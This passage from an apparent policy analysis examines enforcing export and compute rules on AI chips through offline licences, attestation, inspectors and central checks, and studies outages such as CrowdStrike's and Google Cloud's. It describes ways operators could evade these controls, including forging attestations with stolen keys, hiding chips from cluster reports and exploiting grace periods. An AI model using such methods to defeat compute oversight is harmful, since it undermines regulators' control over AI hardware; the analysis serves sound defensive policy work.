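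Some of Nvidia's examples involve chips in scanners and cars, while the proposals mostly cover high-end data-centre chips, though hospitals rent those too. Nvidia also has sales to protect, but the security argument doesn't depend on its motives.

FlexHEG's updatable firmware carries a greater risk than an offline licence, because whoever controlled the updates could send every chip a new rule. An offline licence has no remote command for an attacker to send. Someone who stole the signing key could keep forbidden chips running, but could stop permitted ones only by preventing the regulator from issuing new licences and waiting for the old ones to run out.

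Petrie's reply to the theft of a key is to require several signatures on each licence. The number matters, because a rule that makes licences harder to forge can make them easier to block. With five signers, the possibilities include:

| Signatures that a licence requires | Keys a thief needs to forge one | Signers who must refuse, or be offline, to stop all renewals |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 1 | 5 |
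| Three of five | 3 | 3 |
| Five of five | 5 | 1 |

If every signer has to agree, any one of them can shut the cluster down by refusing to sign. Requiring only three of five signatures avoids this, although a government that is one of the signers would still ask whether the other four might combine against it.

Another reply is to publish the firmware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues want the whole flexHEG system to be open source, so that a Chinese or Malaysian buyer could search the code for a hidden shutdown command. This would answer part of the regulator's complaint, but the buyer would also need to know that the chip was running the published code and that its circuits had no backdoor.

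The most cautious response is a mechanism that can only report, like Fleet Intelligence. Someone who took control of it could learn where chips were and perhaps falsify the reports, but couldn't stop an air-traffic system. Some would still object, as the Chinese regulator did to tracking as well as to remote shutdown. A report-only mechanism also couldn't stop the rack in Shanghai. A rule-maker that can control a chip against its owner's wishes can't also promise the owner that nobody else can control it.

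Some people on the American side also have doubts about the holders of these controls. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asks whether companies can handle sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Governments also have interests besides security. According to The Business Times, Reuters reported in June 2026 that the US had held off blacklisting more than 100 companies it had flagged as security risks, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. An official with an off switch might leave it unused for the same reason, or use it to win a trade dispute.

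### Instruments outside the chip

Inspectors could instead put their own instruments around the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a monitored facility in which inspectors have continuous physical access, tamper-proof cameras record the machines, and separate devices measure power use and network traffic. The operator also declares what it ran and supplies the program, data and saved intermediate results, so that inspectors can rerun small samples of the work on a computer they trust. If their result differs from the operator's by more than normal rounding error, the declaration is probably false.

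This arrangement requires less trust on both sides. The operator can't alter a sealed meter's readings, and the inspectors can't use the meter to switch off a chip from abroad. Each side could take an instrument apart before agreeing to its use. The method may also work for old chips with no suitable security features, though Koopmanschap and Barten say it is an open question whether it would cover every case.

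Inspectors could use a power meter to check how many chips an operator has declared. By one estimate, 1,000 H100s use about a megawatt, so if an operator declared 700 chips and the hall steadily drew a megawatt, inspectors would have good reason to look for another 300. Inspectors couldn't identify the tenant from the meter, and an operator could make the reading ambiguous by running other equipment.

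If the checks leave too much doubt, Koopmanschap and Barten would cut the electricity to the building as a last resort. This is also an off switch, but nobody can hack it from another continent, and it doesn't depend on the chip. It requires someone on site, with the host state's permission, to use it. They set aside objections about sovereignty and don't cover how the US and China would check that each was enforcing the rules at home. Megaspeed's boxes suggest that access could be difficult even where the host government is friendly.

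Inspectors are nevertheless more widely accepted. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include off-chip measurement, and four include kill switches.

### What would settle the point

Knowing where smuggled chips leave the legal supply chain would help in choosing controls. The Shanghai rack has a serial number and Gigabyte presumably has a sales record, so investigators could trace the rack from buyer to buyer. If most smuggled chips disappear between the factory and the data centre, better schedulers and customer checks won't recover them, and the case for tracking or locking chips from the factory becomes much stronger. If most disappear after an approved operator takes delivery, surprise inspections and signed reports might be enough.

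Nobody has published a good estimate of how many exported chips are missing. A regulator could get one by choosing 300 chips at random from export records, demanding to see each one, boxed or not, and having it sign a challenge to rule out replicas. If all 300 were there, the regulator could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the recorded chips were missing. But if a million chips had been exported, 1% would be 10,000. Ruling out a hidden cluster of 1,000 with the same confidence would take a sample of about 3,000.

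## How far can a device's attestation be trusted?

A regulator that asks 300 chips to sign a challenge relies on the signatures, and so does a developer that sends a model's key to an approved machine. A rule-maker that doubts the signatures has to use inspectors, the operator's records, or a lock in the chip that does not depend on the chip's reports.

### What each step rules out

In the IETF's description of attestation, Birkholz and colleagues divide the procedure among several roles. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI, describes how Nvidia's Hopper chips carry out their part. To check an H100 in Johor, a verifier would go through these steps:

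1. The verifier sends the chip a random number to include in its reply. As in C8s, this rules out an old recording.
2. The reply contains the chain of measurements from when the machine started. Since software in the chain doesn't normally measure itself, altered firmware can't simply supply the fingerprint of the approved version.
3. The chip signs the random number and the measurements with its attestation key. Nobody without the key can produce the signature, and any change to the reply on its way to the verifier makes the signature invalid.
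4. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key, through the key that identifies the chip, to Nvidia. A replica can sign with a key of its own, but it has no certificate from Nvidia.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with a list of known good values. This catches a genuine chip that has old or altered firmware.
6. The verifier signs its verdict. A developer or regulator can then check one signature and doesn't need to understand the reports of every make of device.
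7. Whoever receives the verdict applies its own policy. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that lets only its own laptops onto its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. A developer's list of approved machines would work the same way.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

If the H100 passes, the verifier has good evidence that a genuine chip started with approved firmware and signed a reply within the last few seconds. As with C8s, passing gives no evidence of where the chip is or who is using it.

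Whether an attestation reveals a job's purpose depends on how narrow the approved software is. The fingerprint of a program that can run only one model shows what the job is for, but a general training program has the same fingerprint whether a biotechnology company is using it to model proteins or build a chatbot.

The attestation may also be out of date. The random number shows only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may have taken its measurements long before it signed them, and that its state can change immediately afterwards.

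Repeating the check can catch some changes made after a job starts. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network of rented machines that attest again about every 72 minutes, which would mean 280 checks during the biotechnology company's two-week job. Each time, Nvidia's report confirms that the chips are genuine and still in confidential mode, so an operator that turned the mode off would fail the next check. But if an attacker took over an approved program after it started, reports of its start-up fingerprint would stay the same and would not reveal the attack.

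### Checking a program while it runs

In *WarpGuard* (2026), Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, try to detect this kind of takeover. They cite an earlier demonstration in which an attacker used a programming error to redirect a program running on a graphics chip. A start-up check can't detect that attack, because the program file never changes.

An attacker could also exploit the connection between the main processor and the AI chip. The processor tells the chip which program to run and how many parallel threads to divide it into. If an attacker substituted a different approved program or changed the number of threads, checking the processor and the chip separately would find nothing wrong.

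WarpGuard uses a map, made in advance, of the permitted routes through each program. As the program runs, WarpGuard records which block of instructions each group of 32 threads enters, and a verifier compares the record with the map. WarpGuard also records each time the processor starts a program on the AI chip, and with what settings, so the verifier can check whether the main program should have started that program at that point.

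The researchers reproduced the earlier attack, making a program jump to a function that added 10 to a number instead of the one that added 1. Both functions belonged to the approved program, so a simple list of allowed functions wouldn't have caught the jump. WarpGuard caught it because no permitted route led from one function to the other. The evidence for the rest of the design is weaker. The researchers argue that WarpGuard would also detect a substituted program, but the prototype only prints a list of what the processor started, which a person has to inspect.

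Recording all this slows the work. In tests on eight models for image tasks, the most detailed recording made the work 15.5 to 120 times slower, and recording only at the level of functions made it 1.9 to 6.9 times slower. At those lower figures, the biotechnology company's two-week job would take 27 to 97 days. The figures may not apply to that job, because the researchers used a small computer designed for robots, and general-purpose recording tools caused most of the delay in their benchmarks. Lindenmeier and colleagues suggest that future chips could include hardware for this recording.

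A bigger problem for rule enforcement is that WarpGuard trusts the operating system and drivers, which a cluster's operator controls. It protects a robot's owner from outsiders, but a regulator may need attestation that the cluster's owner can't falsify. An attacker inside a program on the AI chip might also alter the record before the processor collects it. The prototype doesn't handle programs that AI frameworks such as PyTorch sometimes generate as they run. Run-time attestation for AI clusters is still at the research stage.

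### From one chip to eight

An AI server contains at least one main processor and several AI chips, and a verifier needs evidence about all of them. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar case in a large network router, where the main slot collects reports from the other slots and sends them on together.

In an AI server, the main processor can collect the other chips' reports. The rental network that attests every 72 minutes places Nvidia's report inside the processor's own signed report, and Asad and colleagues also combine the two in C8s. This prevents an operator from pairing a genuine report from one server's processor with a genuine report from another server's chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the AI chip releases the keys for its protected session only after the whole chain has passed verification.

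This does not cover the links between the AI chips. In Nvidia's B300 servers, eight chips exchange data through switches. The operator runs software called Fabric Manager, which sets up the switches before a tenant's job starts. The operator can give one tenant all eight chips or divide them into groups of four, two or one for different tenants.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested this arrangement in confidential mode and believe that theirs are the first public measurements of it. Both work at Phala, a confidential-computing company. They found a clear boundary between what a tenant can and can't check:

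| A tenant can verify | A tenant cannot verify |
|---|---|
| Its own protected area on the main processor | Which Fabric Manager program set up its group of chips |
| That its chips are genuine and in confidential mode | The settings that Fabric Manager used |
| Which of its chips have links to each other, and whether the links are healthy | The switches' routing tables, which determine where its data can go |

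The separation worked in tests. Two tenants with two chips each ran at the same time, and each tenant could detect only its own chips. Data moved between one tenant's two chips at 510 gigabytes a second. But a tenant that wanted proof of the separation would have to rely on the operator's claims about what is in the right-hand column.

A tenant that rents a single chip with no links to others doesn't have this problem. On the older Hopper servers, the operator avoids sharing the switches by giving one tenant all the chips. For the B300, Yin and Wang suggest signing the routing tables and moving Fabric Manager into a protected area that can produce its own attestation. They had limited time with the server, and a software fault prevented them from testing workloads for a tenant with all eight chips.

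### The cost in speed

Yin and Wang also measured how much confidential mode slows the B300. It did arithmetic at almost full speed. The delays came from moving data between the main processor and the AI chip, because the data has to pass through an encrypted staging area. Each transfer takes about 330 microseconds to set up, and transfers that would normally overlap have to wait for one another.

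| Work on a B300 | Change in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Multiplying large matrices | 0.2% slower |
| Answering requests that arrive at a low, steady rate | 1.1% less output |
| Running "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token | 13.0% and 14.2% less output in two tests |
| Running "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token | 24.7% and 27.6% less output in two tests |
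| Reloading saved work from the main processor before answering | 131% longer wait for the first token |

At these rates, a two-week job on a dense model would take about 16 days, and one on a mixture-of-experts model could take 19. Better software can recover much of the loss. Changing one setting recovered 57% of it for a dense model, and a redesigned loading program cut the time to load a model of about 120 billion parameters from 287 seconds to 8.4.

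Most of the B300 figures come from single runs, and Yin and Wang have since returned the hardware, so small differences between the figures mean little. The larger differences are still a reason for an honest operator to want exemptions from a rule requiring confidential mode for every job. Under such a rule, an operator running mixture-of-experts models might need a third more chips to do the same work.

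### Why a limit on cluster size needs more

Signed reports can prove that a cluster contains at least a certain number of chips, but a regulator enforcing a maximum needs proof that the cluster contains no more than the permitted number.

Suppose a rule allows clusters of up to 750 chips, and an operator has connected 1,000, in 125 servers of eight. The operator could submit attestations from only 90 servers, which hold 720 chips. Every attestation would be genuine, and the total would be under the limit. O'Gara and colleagues warn of this kind of selective reporting, and argue that a regulator therefore needs to verify which devices a cluster includes and how they connect.

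To detect the missing servers, a verifier would need proof that the 720 chips had no fast connection to any others. That proof has to come from the network, including its routing tables and the software that writes them. On the B300, a tenant can't verify these even inside one server. Yin and Wang did not study the separate network that would join 125 servers, so proof about a whole cluster is even further from being available.

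Encrypted links would help, and some of the hardware for them now exists. O'Gara and colleagues noted that the H100 could encrypt its traffic with the main processor, and they expected that later chips would also need to encrypt their traffic with each other. According to its own report, the B300 that Yin and Wang tested was encrypting these chip-to-chip links. However, encryption only stops outsiders from reading the data. To limit the size of the cluster, someone the operator can't overrule would also have to control which chips receive the keys.

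A limit on cluster size may be easier to defeat than an offline licence. To run 1,000 chips without licences, an operator would have to tamper with all 1,000. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices might be enough to pass training results between two clusters that were supposed to be separate. Their open research questions include how to attest a fixed set of chips remotely and how to combine reports from different kinds of equipment.

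Proof of how chips are linked would help less with the US threshold for restricted customers, because that threshold applies whether or not the chips form one cluster. The regulator would need a complete list of the operator's chips so that it could ask what the chips that sent no attestation were doing.

### When a signing key gets out

All these checks assume that the signing key stays inside the chip. Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated some confidential-computing hardware. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, so makers can answer that they never promised to prevent them.

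That answer is reasonable for a tenant that trusts the guards at a data centre and worries only about its software. It is much less useful to a regulator that suspects the operator, because the operator has physical possession of the machines. Birkholz and colleagues similarly say that an owner may trust a device on its own premises but not an identical device in someone else's hands.

Published descriptions also disagree about what confidential mode protects. The paper on the rental network describes the AI chip's memory as encrypted. Yin and Wang, citing a separate security analysis, describe it as closed to outsiders but not encrypted, which would explain why the chip loses so little speed. An attestation confirms that the mode is on, so a regulator would need to know which description is right before deciding how much to rely on the attestation.

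The damage from one stolen key depends on the rule:

| Rule | What a thief could do with one chip's key |
|---|---|
| A model's weights may run only on approved machines | Forge an attestation, obtain the key to the weights and make unlimited copies, if the chip was on the developer's list |
| A chip may be used only in an approved country | Have a computer in Johor answer for one chip that is in Shenzhen; 1,000 smuggled chips would require 1,000 stolen keys |
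| A restricted customer may not rent more than a set amount | Very little, since a dishonest operator can already leave chips out of its count |

The standard remedy for a stolen key is *revocation*. The maker declares that the key's certificate is no longer valid, and every verifier is supposed to check for such declarations before accepting a signature, so that attestations from the stolen key fail.

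However, someone first has to discover that the key was stolen. A forged attestation has a valid signature, so a verifier has no reason to reject it. The verifier might detect the same chip identity in use in two places at once, but otherwise the first sign of the theft could be a copy of the weights on somebody else's machine. Revoking the key can't recover those weights. The regulator also can't be sure which of the chip's earlier reports to trust, because nobody may know when the key was stolen.

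Revocation works best when the theft of a key is an isolated case. If a design flaw lets an owner extract the key from any chip of that model, the owner can move on to another chip each time the maker revokes a certificate. A firmware update may fix the flaw, and verifiers can then require the new version. If the flaw is in the circuits, the maker may have to choose between tolerating some forgeries and telling verifiers to reject the whole model. Suppose thieves have the keys to 10 chips out of 10,000. Rejecting the model would stop forgeries made with those 10 keys, but verifiers would also reject attestations from the 9,990 uncompromised chips.

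A leak at the factory could be worse. Birkholz and colleagues explain that if a manufacturer creates keys outside the chips and copies them in, the keys have to exist unencrypted somewhere in the process, so one leak could expose many. A chip can instead create its own key and never release the secret part. The factory then has to make sure it certifies the right public key, or an attacker could get a certificate for the attacker's own key. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's certificate-signing key could also forge certificates for chips that don't exist.

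### Who runs the verifier?

The maker usually issues the certificates, often supplies the known good values, and may also run the verifier. If Nvidia did all three, a regulator or developer would be relying on Nvidia to vouch for its own chips. Nvidia could pass a chip that should fail, or stop verifying one country's chips. Proof from the device would then depend on a central service run by the company that sells the devices.

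Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to arrange attestation. In the first, which they compare to a passport, the device gets a signed verdict from a verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. One verdict can serve a developer, a scheduler and a regulator, but all three have to trust whoever issued it. In the second, which they compare to an employer's background check, the device gives its evidence to the developer or regulator, which forwards it to a verifier, so each can more easily choose its own verifier.

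Rival governments could each run a verifier and compare results. If Nvidia's service passed a chip and an independent verifier failed it on the same evidence, at least one would be wrong, and engineers could find out why. But independent verifiers would still need Nvidia's certificates, known good values and revocation notices. They also couldn't tell if Nvidia had issued a genuine certificate for a nonexistent chip.

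The operator is a poor choice of verifier for rules that restrain it, because anyone who can edit the list of good values can change the verdict. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a verifier could first produce an attestation about itself. That would help show that nobody had altered its software, but someone would have to check that attestation too.

The verifier's records are also sensitive because they show which machines have weak firmware, and an attacker could use that information to choose targets. Some governments might object to giving a foreign company these records for every cluster in their country.

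Tenants may be able to check a chip without relying on its maker. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, note that many rented AI chips give tenants no access to the maker's attestation. Their program measures how long each part of a chip takes to reach each region of its memory. The pattern is stable enough to serve as a fingerprint, so a tenant can check that it still has the same chip and that the chip is the type it paid for. Network measurements give the chip's rough location. The method is meant for a tenant that doubts its provider. A regulator that trusts neither the tenant nor the provider would have less reason to believe the result, because the program runs in the tenant's own job.

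Enforcement on the chip can still depend on a remote verifier. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a protected timer that restarts a device unless the timer regularly receives fresh verdicts on the device's health. A verifier outside the device issues those verdicts and so determines whether the device keeps running. Offline licences avoid this dependence because the chip checks the regulator's signature, and the regulator doesn't have to trust a report from the chip.

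### If attestation fails

If attestations became easy to forge, offline licensing would be weakened the least of the on-chip designs, because the chip stores only the regulator's public key, which a thief can't use to make new licences. The regulator would still lose one of Petrie's defences against licence hoarding, which is to demand proof that a chip has used its old licences. FlexHEG would be weakened far more, because its devices send encrypted weights to other devices whose keys they recognise. A thief with one device's key could pose as that device and receive the weights.

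If device attestation couldn't be trusted, a central control layer would still have its ownership, billing and job records, but it would lose an independent check on the operator. Its reliability would then depend on the operator's honesty. That might be good enough for an honest operator with dishonest tenants.

If an operator could fake the chip's evidence, dividing the work between the device and the central layer would lose the most, because evidence the operator can't fake is its main advantage over ordinary records. The model rule would fail completely once someone obtained the weights, and the country rule would depend on inspectors again. The customer rule would change less, since the chips never provided evidence of the customer's name.

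*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifying chips' location, verifying their workloads and making hardware tamper-resistant among the field's unsolved problems. Public tests could show how close current chips are to solving them. A chipmaker could give independent teams 20 chips each and publish what it cost them to forge the first attestation and the tenth. The cost of the first matters most for the model rule, because a thief needs the weights only once. The cost of the tenth is a better guide for the country rule, since a smuggler with 1,000 chips would have to repeat the attack 1,000 times.

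Cluster reporting needs a different test. A regulator could ask a cooperative operator to connect 1,000 chips, report 720 and try to conceal the other 280 from a verifier that hasn't been told which sites are part of the test. Makers could also revoke a test certificate without warning and measure how long each verifier takes to reject it. If some verifiers still accepted it a month later, a thief could have used a stolen key for a month after its certificate was revoked.

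## What happens when the enforcement software fails?

A fault in enforcement software can stop far more permitted work than a wrong decision about one customer. For example, if every verifier received each revocation within seconds, a thief would have little time to use a stolen key, but a mistake in the revocation list would spread just as quickly, and verifiers everywhere would start rejecting good chips. Where the check runs partly determines how far a fault spreads and how long it takes to repair.

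### A fault in Google's central check

On 12 June 2025 a fault in one program, Service Control, disrupted Google's cloud services around the world. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) reproduces Google's report on the outage. Service Control checks that each request to a Google service is authorised and within the customer's quota. A central limit on restricted customers would need a similar program.

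On 29 May Google added code to Service Control for extra quota checks. It released the code one region at a time, but the faulty part never ran during the release, because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it. On 12 June a policy change of that kind entered the database with some fields blank by mistake. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control tried to read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

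Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes, and within 40 minutes they had finished disabling the new code with its off switch. Smaller regions recovered first. In one large US region, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from, and the engineers had to slow the restarts. The outage also took down Google's status page, so customers waited about an hour for the first official notice.

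Google said in its preliminary account that existing rented infrastructure was not affected, so the biotechnology company's 1,000 chips would probably have kept working, though the company might not have been able to start another job. However, Google listed its key-management service among the affected products. A developer that kept the key to its weights there might have been unable to release it to a newly approved machine.

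### A fault on 8.5 million machines

The security company CrowdStrike makes the Falcon sensor, a program that runs on customers' computers and blocks malicious software. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows machines a small file of new patterns for the sensor to look for, and many of the machines crashed.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why. The patterns could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st, so the sensor had never looked it up. When one of the new patterns required a specific value, the sensor read past the end of its list. Windows crashed too, because part of the sensor runs in the core of the operating system. CrowdStrike had a separate program to check files before release, but that program was also written for 21 values and passed the file. The company's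 12 automated test cases had all accepted any value in the 21st place.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Machines that were switched off during that time were not affected, but withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already crashed. The company's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) advised customers to restart each machine first, in case it could download the corrected file before crashing again. If that failed, someone had to start Windows in a recovery mode, find the bad file and delete it. Some machines with encrypted disks also needed a recovery key.

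The table lists each fault's reach, recovery and remedies. The estimate of affected Windows machines comes from Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), and the recovery figures for the CrowdStrike fault come from CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

| | Google Cloud | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Every region | 8.5 million devices, under 1% of Windows machines |
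| Recovery | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes for Service Control; about 7.5 hours for the last product | Over 97% of sensors online after 5 days; about 99% after 10 |
| Who made the repairs | Google's engineers, centrally | Often the customers' own staff, one machine at a time |
| Main remedies | Spread data gradually; let requests through if a check breaks; add random delays to restarts | Release files in stages; test every new pattern; let customers choose when to install |

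The number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is close to a full recovery.

Both companies released new code in stages but sent new data to everyone at once, and in both cases the data triggered a fault that had been in the code for weeks or months. CrowdStrike's customers could stay one or two versions behind on the sensor, but not on the pattern files. This matters for AI clusters because most enforcement rules would be data. Customer limits, lists of approved programs and revoked certificates all change more often than the software that reads them.

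Certifying the software wouldn't solve this. CrowdStrike puts every Windows version of its sensor through Microsoft's certification tests, using the pattern files current at the time. The first version with the fault came out in February 2024, almost five months before the file that triggered it.

Devices that run their own checks can therefore still fail together if they all take updates from the same company. Moving a check from a central service to the device mainly changes how a failure is repaired. Google could fix its own machines within hours, whereas CrowdStrike had to rely on people who could reach the customers' machines.

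### An expired certificate and a missing limit

Devices can also fail without receiving an update. In March 2025, many second-generation Chromecasts and Chromecast Audios, which stream video or music, stopped working. Owners saw a message that their device was "untrusted" and that the system couldn't verify it (Cluley, 2025, *Chromecast chaos*).

The likely cause was an expired certificate. Bitdefender gave that explanation, but Android Authority noted that Google had not explained the failure and that the theory came from outside analysts. Google's later updates didn't give a cause either. A user on Google's support forum reported getting around part of the problem by setting the date back to 8 March, which is circumstantial evidence for the theory.

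Google (2025) acknowledged the failure on 10 March, began sending new firmware on the 13th and declared the problem fixed on the 17th. Devices had to be online to receive the firmware. Owners who had tried a factory reset, which is standard advice for a faulty device, could not set the device up again until they had a new version of Google's phone app, which reached all users on the 20th.

An AI chip's attestation also depends on certificates. If one near the top of the chain expired, every chip that relied on it could fail verification on the same day, even though nobody had attacked or changed the chips. A central service could accept the old certificate for another week while engineers replaced it. Chips that checked certificates themselves would need new firmware and would have to be able to install it while the check was failing.

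When Nvidia's enforcement software failed, it stopped restricting the hardware. Nvidia sold the RTX 3060, a gaming card, with a limit on how fast it could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In March 2021 it published a *driver*, the software through which a computer controls the card, that left out part of the limit. Notebookcheck reported that the driver restored mining speed to between 45 and 50 million calculations a second, up from 25 million. *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*, a TechRadar article, quotes an Nvidia spokesman as saying that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people could still download copies.

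Nvidia responded by requiring a newer driver for cards shipped from mid-May 2021, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021). Owners of cards already sold could keep using the faulty driver, and those who were mining had a strong incentive to do so.

Petrie cited this restriction as evidence that offline licensing was feasible. The comparison still supports the claim that Nvidia can build such a feature quickly, but it also supports Petrie's warning about flawed official firmware, since nobody had to break into anything to defeat the limit. If a manufacturer accidentally signed a test version of its licensing firmware without the licence check, a smuggler would need only one copy to get around the check. A cloud company that accidentally switched off a customer limit could switch it back on for everyone the same afternoon.

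### When one chip stops the whole job

Another possible weakness of on-chip licensing is that a very small error rate on each chip can add up to a large one for a whole training job. Chips training a large model constantly exchange results, so if one stops, the others usually have to wait until the operator replaces it and restarts the job from the last saved copy.

Suppose each chip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a wrongful refusal when it renews its licence. The chance that all the chips renew successfully is 0.99999 multiplied by itself once for each chip, and the chance that the job stops is one minus that:

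| Chips in the job | Chance that a renewal stops the job |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 16,384 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 63% |

These figures for on-chip licensing should be compared with the faults that operators already deal with. Even on the generous assumption that ordinary hardware trouble stops each chip only once in 50 years, a cluster of 16,384 chips would have about 328 such faults a year, or nearly one a day. Petrie's sample licence lasts just under six days of continuous use, so the cluster would renew about 63 times a year. If each renewal had a 15% chance of being wrongly refused, refusals would stop the job about ten times a year.

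The stops would also waste little of the cluster's capacity. If each one wasted half an hour of the whole cluster's time, ten would use up about 0.06% of its yearly capacity. Under this assumption, about one in 3,000 renewals would have to be refused before refusals stopped the job as often as the hardware did. The calculation is therefore a good reason to test the firmware carefully and keep spare chips, but only a weak argument against licensing.

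It also assumes that the refusals are independent, like coin tosses. But in each of the four incidents, one mistake affected a great many machines. If an expired certificate stopped all 16,384 chips for a week, the operator would lose as much computing time as in more than 30 years of the random refusals. Spare chips wouldn't help, since they would have the same certificate.

Spare licences would reduce this risk, because chips could keep working while the regulator's service was down. An isolated cluster would also not receive a faulty update until someone brought one in. But stored licences are useless if the firmware that reads them has a fault.

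### An hour without the central check

Most AI clusters would lose much less if admission control failed for an hour. Kubernetes, for example, can send each new request to an outside program for approval. If the program doesn't answer in time, a setting called the *failure policy* determines what happens. Under "Fail", the default, Kubernetes rejects the request (fail closed). Under "Ignore", it skips this check and continues processing the request (fail open).

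With the policy on "Fail", no new jobs could start during the hour, but running jobs would continue because Kubernetes had already checked them. If the cluster's jobs lasted two days on average, about 2% of its chips would become free during the hour and sit idle for an average of half an hour. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, that would waste about 1,000 chip-hours, compared with 100,000 if a fault stopped every chip for the hour.

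The outage can also affect a running job if one of its servers breaks, because Kubernetes treats the replacement as a new request and rejects it. Under the 50-year assumption, a job on 16,384 chips would have about a 4% chance of needing a replacement in any given hour. If the approval program runs on the same cluster it checks, the policy can also stop the program from being replaced after a crash, so administrators usually exempt it.

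"Ignore" avoids all these delays, but a restricted customer with a limit of 750 chips could use the hour to start a job on 1,000. The job would keep running after the check came back, because admission control checks a job only once. An operator that fails open therefore needs to record every request it lets through, check them all afterwards and cancel any jobs that break the rule. The customer would gain 250 chip-hours for each hour of the outage and of the review that followed.

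Google plans to make Service Control fail open. That seems right for an ordinary quota, where the worst result is probably some unplanned use. The three sample rules need different answers, because some violations are easier to reverse than others:

| Rule | What failing open would allow | Can someone reverse it? | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved country | A smuggled chip works until the check returns | Mostly, if the chip stops afterwards | Open for a limited time |
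| Customer limit | A restricted customer starts a job that is too large | Mostly, by cancelling the job | Open for established customers, closed for new and restricted ones |
| Approved machines for a model | An unapproved machine gets the key to the weights | No | Closed |

Failing open for everyone would also give someone trying to evade the rules a reason to cause outages, for example by flooding the approval program with requests. The policy in the middle row avoids this by using the operator's earlier decisions. A hospital that passed the check the day before an outage could start its job during the outage, while a company that opened its account that morning would have to wait.

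A developer that fails closed on the model rule accepts that its service may stop if the verifier stops. Protected hardware won't prevent this because, as Asad and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't guarantee availability.

### How long a grace period?

A *grace period* would let a chip keep running for a fixed time after its licence expires, while the operator obtains a new one. But an offline chip can't distinguish a broken licence service from a regulator's refusal to renew, so a diverted chip would get the same extra time as one in legitimate use.

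The lengths of the real outages give some idea of what different grace periods would cover:

| Grace period | Long enough for a repair like | Extra work from 1,000 diverted chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Google's repair of Service Control | 4,000 chip-hours |
| 1 day | The recovery of every affected Google product | 24,000 chip-hours |
| 14 days | The Chromecast repair, including reset devices | 336,000 chip-hours |

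The last figure equals the biotechnology company's entire job. A diverted chip would also have whatever remained on its current licence, which could be almost six more days with Petrie's sample licence. It could then use any spare licences in its memory, which the regulator has signed in advance and which are effectively a grace period.

A grace period of a few days seems a reasonable compromise for the country rule. Smugglers want chips that will work for years, so a few extra days would add little to what a diverted chip is worth. If the regulator wanted to stop a dangerous training run, even one day might be too long. The chip could instead run at 1% of its performance during the grace period, as in the RAND design. That would let staff test the chip and install a fix but would effectively stop a training job.

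In Petrie's design, a chip loses the unused part of its licence when it powers off, so after a power cut all 16,384 chips in a cluster would need new licences at once. If they had no spares and requested them online, the licence service could face the same rush that overloaded Google's database. Each chip could wait a random time before requesting a licence and retry less often after each failure, which is how Google plans to prevent a repeat. If the design stored used licences in a small supply of fuses, frequent power cuts would use up that supply faster than the regulator had planned.

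A grace period can't help if the licensing firmware itself crashes, because the chip then never checks how much time it has left.

### Staging updates and undoing them

CrowdStrike now sends new files to a small test group first, then to larger groups in turn. Between steps it waits to see whether machines crash or false detections jump. Google has also promised to roll out policy data gradually. The same method would suit enforcement rules, with one change for AI clusters.

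The manufacturer should update one whole cluster at a time, starting with its own test cluster and then perhaps one whose owner has agreed to take the risk in exchange for a discount. Many companies instead choose the first group at random, perhaps 1% of all machines. With AI chips, a faulty update to a random 1% could stop nearly every large job, because a training job on 1,000 chips would have about ten of them in that group.

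Staging also delays urgent changes. CrowdStrike sent its pattern files out quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. If a verifier's operator spread a revocation over 24 hours, a thief could keep using the stolen key for up to a day wherever the update arrived last. The operator could instead decide how quickly to release each change by how much harm a mistake could do. Revoking one chip's certificate would at worst stop the job that chip is working on, so the revocation could go out at once. Revoking the certificate for a whole model of chip could stop hundreds of thousands of chips, so that revocation should go out in stages unless thieves are already using the certificate.

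When an update goes wrong, engineers usually return to the previous version. Licensing firmware makes this harder, because the chip has to reject older versions. Petrie asks owners to raise the chip's minimum version number when they first install the new firmware. If they did this immediately and the firmware then proved faulty, they could not return to the old version.

The manufacturer could wait a week or two before asking owners to raise the minimum version number. A dishonest owner could use that time to go back to the old code, but would fail an attestation that reported the minimum version. Alternatively, the manufacturer could release the old code again under a higher version number. This would be a temporary repair, because it would bring back any security flaws the update had fixed.

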